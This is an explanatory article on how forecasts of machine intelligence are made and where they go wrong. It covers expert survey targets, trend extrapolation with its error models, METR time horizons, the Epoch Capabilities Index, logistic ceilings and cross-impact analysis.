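# How forecasts of machine intelligence handle interacting trends, sudden jumps and human-centred assumptions

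## What is being forecast, and the terms used

Forecasts of machine intelligence are estimates of when AI systems will match or exceed human abilities, at one kind of work or at nearly all of it. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the subject in 2016 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced the earliest expert survey to 1973. Almost all the British and American computer scientists surveyed expected human-level machines to be more than twenty years away.

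Forecasts made in 2026 differ widely. In April and May, the median expert on a large panel forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive work, would arrive in 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that superhuman AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

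Definitions account for part of the gap. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists, roughly, once a company would choose AI alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. This milestone covers one profession and could be reached inside one company. The panel's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation and requires that customers can buy the system.

But different definitions can't fully explain the difference between the forecasts. The November forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would exist before 2028, and that requires more skill than the panel's definition does. The two groups also used different methods and had different evidence, half a year apart. Forecasters also simply disagree. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*,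 a report from the research organisation RAND, that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### The targets

Two widely cited targets come from a series of surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. It defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when machines working without human help can do every task better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the equivalent for occupations, the point when machines could be built to do any job better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. For both, respondents were told to think of "feasibility, not adoption".

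Respondents collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116, even though the two targets seem nearly the same, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what accounts for the difference. Reports that AI researchers expect full human-level performance in 2047 and reports that they expect it in 2116 may therefore be based on the same survey.

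The abbreviation HLMI has more than one meaning. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had earlier used it for a machine able to do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is much less demanding than "every task". In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* it stands for human-level machine intelligence, meaning AI better than humans at every cognitive task, and the median respondent to that group's earlier survey expected it in 2030. The respondents were also different. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them, with a warning that it oversimplifies, as junior AI professionals who expect HLMI by 2040 and fear what might follow.

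Muehlhauser tried to put numbers on the Müller and Bostrom definition. The machine should be able to do 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics as well as the median paid worker, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Changing any of these thresholds changes the forecast date. The Forecasting Research Institute set a much lower cost limit for AGI, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Its AGI must also outperform the 90th-percentile professional, measured by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation.

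"AGI" has no settled meaning either. The public forecasting platform Metaculus defines it by four conditions, which include general robotic abilities but nothing about sustained independent work or new scientific ideas. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* considers that definition both too strict and too loose, because a system could do most remote jobs but fail the robotics condition, or meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most of those jobs.

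| Target | What has to be possible | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| FAOL, Grace and colleagues | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional work in every mainly non-physical occupation, on sale, at up to five times human cost | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
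| AGI, Metaculus in February 2026, from 80,000 Hours | Four conditions, robotics among them | 2033 |
| "HLMI", AI Futures Project | Every cognitive task, better than humans | 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, Lifland and colleagues | AI alone worth more to a company than the best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 |

### Capability, deployment and effects on society

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that forecasts tend to treat as one. A capability exists once one system has it, most likely inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes later, when widely used products and workflows incorporate the capability. Societal transformation begins when the effects become measurable in productivity, labour markets or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both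 be right.

The superhuman AI researcher belongs entirely to the capability stage. The panel's AGI also involves deployment, because the system must be commercially available at a bounded cost. The panellists were also forecasting the year in which more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it first does. These requirements push the 2050 date later, though they seem unlikely to add two decades.

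Specialists make this mistake too. The survey question explicitly excluded adoption, but Sarma and colleagues write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. That requirement would explain why FAOL's date is so late. Although respondents may have had adoption in mind anyway, the definition does not explain the 69 years.

### Dates as probabilities

A single year is shorthand for a probability distribution. For each future year *t*, the forecaster states the probability that the event will have happened by then:

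F(t) = P(event happens in or before year t)

The curve can only rise, and it levels off below 100% if the event may never happen. The median is the year in which it passes 50%. Other points on the curve matter as much. The researchers who gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 also gave it a 10% chance by 2027, so both years can be quoted accurately from the same forecast.

Few people can draw such a curve freehand, so Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of year and probability, fitted a smooth distribution to each person's three points, and averaged the distributions. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the analyst has to choose how to do both the fitting and the averaging.

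"Median" also means the middle answer when a group's answers are put in order. Extreme answers hardly affect it, but they can shift the mean a lot. When Müller and Bostrom polled the most-cited living AI scientists, the median year given for a 50% chance of HLMI, as they defined it, was 2050. The mean was 2072 because some answers were much later. The standard deviation was 110 years, a spread that neither average shows.

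The 2050 date is conditional, which headlines omit. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median estimates were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%, which moves the median from 2050 to the late 2050s. This calculation is rough, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

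### Three families of method

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) divides forecasting techniques into statistical and judgemental ones. Among the statistical techniques, it helps to distinguish extending a single trend from modelling several trends together.

Trend extension fits a curve to past measurements and forecasts the date at which the curve will reach a level that stands for the target. The best-known success is in chess. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a machine would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. A common measure today is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The evaluation organisation METR found that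 the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, a one-hour horizon becomes sixteen hours after four doublings, or 28 months. General intelligence has no rating like Kasparov's to serve as the target level, so the forecaster has to decide which time horizon, if any, counts as reaching it.

Models of several trends take more inputs: growth in computing power, improvement in algorithms, investment, and often an estimate of how far AI can substitute for human researchers. Many combine the first two into effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. The output is usually a distribution over the dates at which effective compute reaches a required amount, so the forecast depends heavily on how that amount is set. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, consider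 three ways to set it for the full automation of coding: time horizons, company revenue, and labour uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up human workers, here software engineers). They concede that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to full automation, or whether any finite one would.

The output can change quickly when such inputs change. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. Among other changes, he had shortened the estimated doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 months to 4 and cut the horizon needed at 80% success from three years to one. The first revision followed new measurements, while the second was a judgement prompted by how impressive one new model seemed.

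In forecasts based on expert judgement, respondents use whatever they know to give probabilities or dates, which an analyst then combines. Examples include surveys, prediction markets and forecasting tournaments, whose most accurate regular participants are called superforecasters. The main advantage of this approach is that people can answer questions for which no series of measurements exists, but they leave most of their reasoning unstated. Muehlhauser found that almost no forecaster gave enough detail for anyone else to locate the point of disagreement, and that when he seemed to change someone's mind about part of the argument, their overall date rarely shifted. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys of AI researchers, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that trustworthy quantitative models are better where they exist, and that the survey forecasts are rough estimates.

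These families influence one another, so agreement between them counts as evidence, but for less than the number of methods would imply. Sarma and colleagues take the recent shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods. Muehlhauser had already doubted that independence in 2016, because experts had known the famous extrapolations of computer hardware for years and may have absorbed them. Survey respondents in 2026 can also read the trend charts and the model outputs.

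### Mechanism and reference class

A forecaster can reason from a mechanism, meaning an account of what causes progress and how fast each cause operates. Models built on effective compute are used this way. The alternative is to find a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the present one, and look at how those cases turned out.

Reference classes and mechanisms can suggest different lags between AI's capabilities and their economic effects. Sarma and colleagues recount that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Using electrification as the reference class, we would expect AI's effects on the economy to lag far behind its abilities. But factories had to install electrical equipment, while software spreads over existing connections, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. That mechanism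 suggests a shorter lag, but doesn't establish its length, because signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller change than reorganising a firm around one.

The main difficulty in using a reference class is deciding which cases belong in it, and there is no earlier AGI for comparison. Reasoning from a mechanism avoids that problem but depends on unknown quantities. An old and popular version is to estimate how much computation the human brain performs and project when a computer that powerful will be affordable. Muehlhauser had seen estimates of the brain's computation that differed by many orders of magnitude, and he put very little weight on the resulting dates.

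### Interaction, jumps and the human yardstick

Each of these methods must account for interacting trends, in which the level or growth of one quantity changes the growth of another. For instance, when AI systems take over part of AI research, the speed at which algorithms improve starts to depend on how capable the systems are. Evidence of this effect was the largest reason for the November forecast of 2027.

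A discontinuity is a jump in a measured quantity well above its earlier trend, and forecasters state its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. A possible case occurred between 20 April and 8 May 2026, while the expert panel was still answering its questions. The longest time horizon on record at 80% success rose from 1.5 hours to 3 hours 6 minutes, already within the range that the median expert and superforecaster expected for the end of the year. The jump was about one doubling, which is well under a year of progress given doubling times of four to seven months.

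Anthropocentric assumptions treat human abilities, human brains or what people find difficult as the natural scale for machines. HLMI is itself an example, because a machine that reaches human level at the last occupation on the list will probably already be vastly superhuman at many or most of the others, as Muehlhauser noted.

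## Extending a single trend and measuring its error

Researchers have tested trend extension on the costs of dozens of manufactured goods and measured how fast the error grows as forecasts reach further ahead. The data series for AI are much shorter and change faster.

### Improvement with time, improvement with production

In 1965 Gordon Moore showed that the number of transistors on a microchip was growing exponentially with time. The Caltech professor Carver Mead supplied the name "Moore's law", as *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) recounts. Researchers now use the name for any technology whose cost falls by a steady percentage each year. The cost after *t* years is then

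p(t) = p₀ e^(μt)

where p₀ is the starting cost and μ, the rate of change, is negative when the technology improves. The logarithm of the cost falls along a straight line with slope μ, so forecasters usually work with logarithms.

Wright's law is older and puts experience in the place of time. Theodore Wright studied the cost of aeroplanes in 1936. In his explanation, which *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) summarises, labour costs fell as workers gained experience with the process and got better tools. In its general form, cost falls by the same percentage with each doubling of *x*, the number of units ever produced:

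p(x) = p₁ x^(−b)

Here p₁ is the cost of the first unit and *b* sets how fast people learn.

The choice between the laws matters if production slows down, because costs would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law but more slowly under Wright's. Someone forecasting AI progress faces the same choice when predicting the effect of a slowdown in spending. Past data rarely show which law is right, because when production grows exponentially, as x = e^(gt), Wright's law becomes p₁e^(−bgt), which is Moore's law with μ = −bg.

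Béla Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared the two laws and several alternatives on a large collection of cost histories. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's "not far behind", according to the passage that *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes. Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), which uses nearly the same data, describes the result as a rough tie. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly better. When one law predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, by a similar amount, so getting the same date from both adds little evidence that the date is right.

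### How far off a trend forecast is likely to be

Farmer and Lafond wanted a forecast that came with its own error bars. They modelled the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year the logarithm changes by the drift μ plus a random shock *n* with standard deviation *K*. In this random walk, a shock shifts the starting point for every later year, whereas with an ordinary fitted line the forecaster would expect the next value to be back on the line. The forecaster therefore starts from the latest observation and adds the average past change once for each year ahead.

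This forecast can go wrong because new shocks pile up, and also because the forecaster only has an estimate of the drift. Over τ years the shocks contribute a variance of K²τ. An average of *m* past yearly changes has a variance of K²/m, and an error in the drift repeats every year, so it contributes K²τ²/m. Together:

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Suppose K is 0.2 and someone uses six past changes to forecast six years ahead. The variance is 0.04 × (6 + 36/6) = 0.48, and the standard deviation is 0.69. Because the logarithms are natural, one standard deviation is a factor of e^0.69, or about two. The true value therefore has about a two-in-three chance of lying between half and double the forecast. Both sources of error contribute equally here, but uncertainty about the drift is the larger source when the forecast reaches further ahead than the length of the record.

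A factor of two understates the typical error because it assumes the forecaster knows K. Estimating K from the same six changes multiplies the expected squared error by (m−1)/(m−3), which is 5/3 for m = 6, and raises the typical error to a factor of 2.4. Real shocks also tend to carry over from one year to the next. With the amount of carry-over that Farmer and Lafond found to match their data, the factor is roughly three.

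They tested the model by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from a past date with only the data available then and comparing them with what happened. From 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer, they kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on the five most recent yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the version without carry-over predicted. With a carry-over parameter of 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual ones at nearly every horizon. That match is partly built in, because they chose the value to fit the errors. Averaging the estimates for individual technologies gave only 0.25.

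Beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few series were long enough to check. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies because their full records showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. This selection makes the method look better than it is, since a forecaster at the time would not have known which technologies to drop.

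Cost trends have been steady enough to extend, provided that the forecast is a range. Using 33 years of data, Farmer and Lafond expected the price of solar panels to keep falling by about 10% a year, and gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. They also found that faster-improving technologies had noisier trends. The fastest in their set was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by more than half each year. METR's time horizon for AI has been growing more than threefold a year, so its trend may be noisy too.

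### How METR measures the time horizon

Kokotajlo and colleagues consider the time horizon the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding, despite its flaws. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation produces it. METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For tasks without reliable human times, it relies on estimates. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and a program scores the results. Finally METR fits a curve to the agent's chance of success on a task of length *t*:

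P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The 50% time horizon is *h*, since the formula gives one half when t equals h. The steepness β determines how much shorter the 80% horizon is. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The horizon measures task difficulty, and an agent may take far less time than a person to do the same task. It also doesn't cleanly separate the tasks an agent can do from those it can't. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

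The seven-month doubling time covers the whole period from 2019 to 2025. For the current pace, Kokotajlo uses four months and his co-author Eli Lifland uses 4.5. METR's latest large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but that models were weaker on tasks that need judgement. One of these tasks was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. A trend measured on tasks that a program can mark may therefore not hold for tasks that people have to assess.

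### How Epoch AI merges many benchmarks

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on a much wider range of tests, combining results from more than three dozen benchmarks and requiring at least four scores for each model. No model has scores on every benchmark, so the index relies on benchmarks that models have in common. If two models have scores on the same benchmark, their results help to show how hard it is, which helps to estimate the capability of a third model with scores on both that benchmark and a harder one.

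Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows how to calculate a similar index that covers only mathematics. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once.

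The units of the ECI are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, which can move earlier scores by a few points, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index.

The best score rose from 137 in September 2024 to 162 in June 2026. Epoch AI fits a straight line to the record-setting "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The line rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the earlier kind of model. Using data up to the start of September 2026, Epoch AI extended the line to 12 November and got 168.0, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out that week and scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. That score is at the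 upper edge of the interval and six points above the line, which would take about five more months to reach it. The comparison is approximate because the index may have shifted between September and November.

Epoch AI's interval grows slowly because the method treats a model's distance above or below the line as temporary. It is 8 points wide in June 2026, at the last model in the fit, and 10 points wide at the start of 2027. Farmer and Lafond found that, for technology costs, the random walk, in which surprises persist, forecast better on average than a fitted line. If surprises in AI also persist, an interval of this kind will be too narrow for forecasts several years ahead.

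### From a trend to a date

To get a date, the forecaster chooses a target and counts the doublings needed to reach it:

months = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current level)

A working month is about 167 hours. Going from the May 2026 record of 3.1 hours to 167 hours takes log₂(54) = 5.75 doublings. This would take 23 months if the doubling time is four months, or 40 months if it is seven. The table starts from May 2026 and also includes the two requirements Kokotajlo has used for automated coding.

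| Target at 80% success | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.75 | 23 months: April 2028 | 40 months: September 2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | 37 months: June 2029 | 65 months: October 2031 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | 44 months: January 2030 | 76 months: September 2032 |

Kokotajlo's own median of mid-2028 is earlier than the table's dates for tasks lasting a working year because it comes from a model with several inputs, not from a fixed doubling time. The table's dates are only for when AI might complete software tasks of a given length, which is far from a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

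Errors in the current level change the forecast dates fairly little. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, reworks METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. This would move the dates in the table by five to eight months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, it could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that remains untested.

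### The choice of starting point

The doubling time depends heavily on the years used to estimate it. In Farmer and Lafond's model, the estimated drift is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years between them. The values in between cancel out, so a different starting year directly changes the forecast.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) estimates the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. At these rates, reaching the working-month target would take about 26, 35 and 40 months, respectively.

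Farmer and Lafond's forecasts of technology costs became more accurate as they lengthened the window from 4 yearly changes to 16, as they should if the underlying rate is stable. People who prefer a short window for AI believe that the rate has changed, which needs its own test. Even if it has, the recent rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the fast period to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that increase can't continue once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation.

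This choice affects the estimate of how much the ECI's growth sped up more than the estimate of its recent pace. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI placed the change of pace in April 2024 and found growth of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. Splitting the models by type instead gave 6 and 14.

A forecast also depends on the choice of curve. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each to earlier data and scored it on later data, mainly over the following six months. Several of the accelerating curves did well on three of the four measures, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. Curves that perform similarly over six months can still differ by years in when they predict a given level of capability will be reached.

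A constant doubling time also assumes that each doubling of the time horizon is about equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, allowing the relationship between human completion time and difficulty for AI to be nonlinear. Difficulty for AI hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted across both ranges mixes easy doublings with hard ones. Above 30 minutes, the relationship was close to the straight line that METR assumes, so the most recent part of the trend is less affected.

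### When the test runs out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it. Differences between them then depend on a few hard tasks, which makes the measurement very noisy. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January and increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, but the newest models could do all but a few of the tasks.

The effect was visible within weeks. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the four-month rate and about two years at the seven-month rate. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite at the time. All the targets in the table are far above 16 hours.

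Merging benchmarks, as the ECI does, helps because new tests can replace old ones. But someone has to keep writing harder tests, and the index depends on which abilities they choose to include.

### Curves that level off

No exponential trend in a physical quantity continues for ever, and the usual model of one that slows down is the logistic curve:

L(t) = A / (1 + e^(−(t−M)/W))

The curve starts out almost exponential, is steepest at the midpoint *M*, and flattens towards the ceiling *A*. *W* sets how long this takes. METR decided against fitting this curve to the time-horizon data to estimate the ceiling, because growth had shown no sign of slowing and small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings.

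The algebra shows why. Long before the midpoint, the curve is very nearly

L(t) ≈ A e^(−M/W) × e^(t/W)

In the early part of the curve, the ceiling A and the midpoint M appear only in the combination A e^(−M/W), so doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by W ln 2 leaves that part unchanged. W ln 2 is the early doubling time. If it is seven months, ceilings of 100 hours and 1,000 hours fit the early data equally well, with midpoints about 23 months apart.

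A logistic curve falls noticeably below the matching exponential only as it nears its ceiling. The percentage shortfall equals the share of the ceiling already reached, so it is 10% at a tenth of the ceiling and 50%, or one doubling, at half. One measurement with an interval as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6 could not reveal even a 50% shortfall. The lack of a visible slowdown is therefore weak evidence that the ceiling is far away.

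A technology can also escape its ceiling when a new approach replaces the old one. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, model the history of AI this way, as a sum of logistic curves:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t−mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Each wave *i* has its own ceiling aᵢ, midpoint mᵢ and width wᵢ. The paper fits this model to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and checks the result against counts of AI papers. In the fitted model, the current wave grows fastest around 2024 and declines around 2035–2040 "if no fundamental technological innovation emerges". The paper concludes that AI is unlikely to surpass humans comprehensively in the foreseeable future.

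That conclusion doesn't follow from the counts. The number of notable systems or papers can level off while the systems improve faster, and the ECI has risen more quickly since September 2024 than before. The counts also end in 2023, just before the current wave's estimated midpoint, so the fit has to infer the wave's ceiling from its lower half. According to the paper, each new wave began with a theoretical breakthrough. The sum of curves cannot predict the next wave, so the projected decline depends on assuming that none will come.

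## Estimating how events affect each other's probabilities

A forecast that extends a single trend leaves out the events that could change it and how those events might affect one another. Early forecasts for the personal computer, the mobile phone and the internet went wrong in this way. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), forecasters did not imagine that falling prices would combine with network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it.

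### Cross-impact analysis

Cross-impact analysis adjusts the probability of each event for the occurrence of others. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, traces it to work he did with Olaf Helmer in 1966. Their first version was a card game for the company Kaiser Aluminum. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether an event happened, and the back of its card listed the changes to the chances of other events. Gordon and Hayward turned this into a computer program in 1968. The method has five steps:

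1. List the events that matter, usually between 10 and 40.
2. Ask experts for the probability that each event will happen by a given year.
3. For every pair, ask how the occurrence of one event would change the probability of the other, and then ask the same question in reverse.
4. Simulate the future many times. In each run, the computer picks an event at random, decides by a random draw whether it happens, adjusts the probabilities of the others, and continues until it has settled every event.
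5. Count how often each event happened. That share of the runs is its revised probability.

The 1968 program expressed the effects as scores from −10 to +10. A later version works with odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a probability p. If one event raises another's probability from 25% to 60%, the odds rise from 0.33 to 1.5, so the program multiplies them by 4.5. Multiplying odds keeps the probability below 100% no matter how many events raise it.

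Gordon illustrates the method with five possible developments in the chemical industry. One of them, falling returns on conventional research, starts with a probability of 20%. To see how computerised research would affect it, he sets the probability of computerised research to 100% and reruns the simulation. The chance of falling returns drops to 13%.

But the simulation used an expert estimate that computerised research would cut the chance of falling returns to 5%. The random order of events probably explains the difference. In about half the runs, the computer settles whether returns fall before it settles whether research is computerised, so computerised research can't affect the result. The average of 20% and 5% is 12.5%. The revised probability therefore depends on a programming choice as well as on what the experts believe.

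### Probabilities that cannot all be true

Experts can't choose all these numbers freely. For any two events A and B,

P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

Suppose an expert says that A has a probability of 0.7, that B has a probability of 0.5, and that B would have a probability of 0.6 if A happened. Then 0.5 = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × P(B given not A), so P(B given not A) has to be 0.08/0.3, or about 0.27. If the expert estimates it at 0.4 instead, the formula gives B a probability of 0.54, so at least one of the expert's four numbers is wrong.

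Some answers are impossible whatever the expert says about the case without A. Since P(B given not A) must lie between 0 and 1,

(P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(A) ≤ P(B given A) ≤ P(B) / P(A)

In the example, P(B given A) has to be between 0.29 and 0.71. An answer of 0.8 would require B to have a probability of −0.2 if A did not happen.

The three numbers also determine how B affects A. A and B both happen with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so P(A given B) must be 0.42/0.5 = 0.84. Gordon checks his answers against the permitted range, but this does not detect conflicts between the two directions, which occur in eight of the ten pairs in his own matrix. For example, he gives computerised research a probability of 25% and estimates that it would cut the probability of falling returns to 5%, so the chance of both is 1.25%. But he also gives falling returns a probability of 20% and estimates that they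 would raise the probability of computerised research to 50%, which makes the chance of both 10%.

People can easily give such answers while reasoning sensibly about causes. For example, computerised research might keep returns from falling, and falling returns might push companies to use computers. But a conditional probability covers every future in which the event happens, including those where the influence ran the other way.

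What the experts assumed when they gave the initial probabilities also matters. If the 0.5 for B meant "if A does not happen", B's overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57, and the purpose of the exercise is to find that figure. If the experts had already allowed for A, there is nothing to adjust, and the exercise serves mainly to expose inconsistencies. Gordon considers what people learn by resolving these inconsistencies one of the exercise's major benefits.

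Step 3 requires n² − n judgements for *n* events, which is 90 for ten events and 1,560 for forty. Gordon writes that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". If the experts are consistent, half of these judgements are redundant, because the judgement about A given B determines the one about B given A. A full set of pairs also leaves out interactions among three or more events. A complete description of ten events that either happen or don't would take 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 probabilities.

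Influence diagrams, which the National Research Council describes, reduce the work by requiring estimates only for direct links. The forecaster draws an arrow from each event to those it directly affects. If no event has more than two arrows pointing to it, ten events need at most 40 probabilities, and these can't contradict one another. But the arrows can't form a loop, so two events that affect each other have to appear several times, at different dates. Conditional trees, a proposed correction for AI forecasts, also limit the number of questions by following only the most informative branches.

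All these methods rely on people judging conditional probabilities well. Gordon calls the assumption that people judge these more accurately than ordinary probabilities "unproved".

### Applying events to a trend

In trend impact analysis, an analyst first extends a trend into a baseline curve that assumes nothing unusual will happen, then lists events that could change it. For each event, experts estimate how likely it is over time, how soon its effect would start, when the effect would peak and how large it would be. A computer draws events at random, adds their effects to the baseline, and repeats this many times to produce a range of curves.

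For example, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising 14 points a year, so the baseline for the next two years is a gain of 28. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a chip shortage will cut the second year's gain by 8 points, to 6. The expected gain over the two years falls to 28 − 0.25 × 8 = 26 points. But the actual gain would be either 28 or 20, so the range is more informative than the expected gain.

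The simplest version treats events as independent. Gordon thinks combining cross-impact analysis with simulation models is especially promising, because events can then change both the curve and each other's probabilities. The forecast still omits any event that nobody thought to list, as do models of AI progress based on computing power and investment.

### Technological convergence

Whole fields can affect one another through technological convergence, in which separate fields combine and advances in one make new uses of the others possible. In *Technology*, part of the *Global Trends 2040* report, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) gives the example of the smartphone, which depended on decades of research into electronics, antennas, materials, batteries, telecommunications networks and user interfaces. ODNI expects AI, fast telecommunications and biotechnology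 to converge by 2040 and enable rapid breakthroughs. It gives no probability or measure of convergence, so this forecast will be hard to score.

Delcour, Duncan and colleagues (2020) were four military officers and a diplomat studying at the US Army War College. In *Estimation of Technology Convergence by 2035*, they began with 31 innovations in eight fields and used network analysis, structured group discussion and, by their own account, intuition to select six convergences. A full cross-impact matrix for 31 innovations would have needed 930 judgements. They expected robotics, AI and autonomous systems to benefit most from advances in other fields, and nanotechnology and neurotechnology to help the other fields but benefit little themselves.

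The team described its confidence as high, although none of its members were experts in these fields. It forecast that by 2025 large cities in technologically sophisticated countries would probably "integrate operations" by combining AI, autonomous systems, 5G and computing close to the sensors. The forecast set no threshold for integration, so nobody can say for certain whether it was right. Another was that innovations in five fields would "highly likely" allow AI to manage decentralised networks by 2035. If this requires all five innovations, and each has an independent 90% chance, the chance of getting them all is 59%.

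Researchers also try to measure convergence directly. *AI-Enhanced Multi-Dimensional Measurement of Technological Convergence through Heterogeneous Graph and Semantic Learning* (2025) reviews the main methods, which mostly use patents. Patent offices assign each patent to technical classes, so researchers can see which classes occur together. They can also count citations between fields, or use language models to measure how similar the texts are. Some researchers combine several measures into one score.

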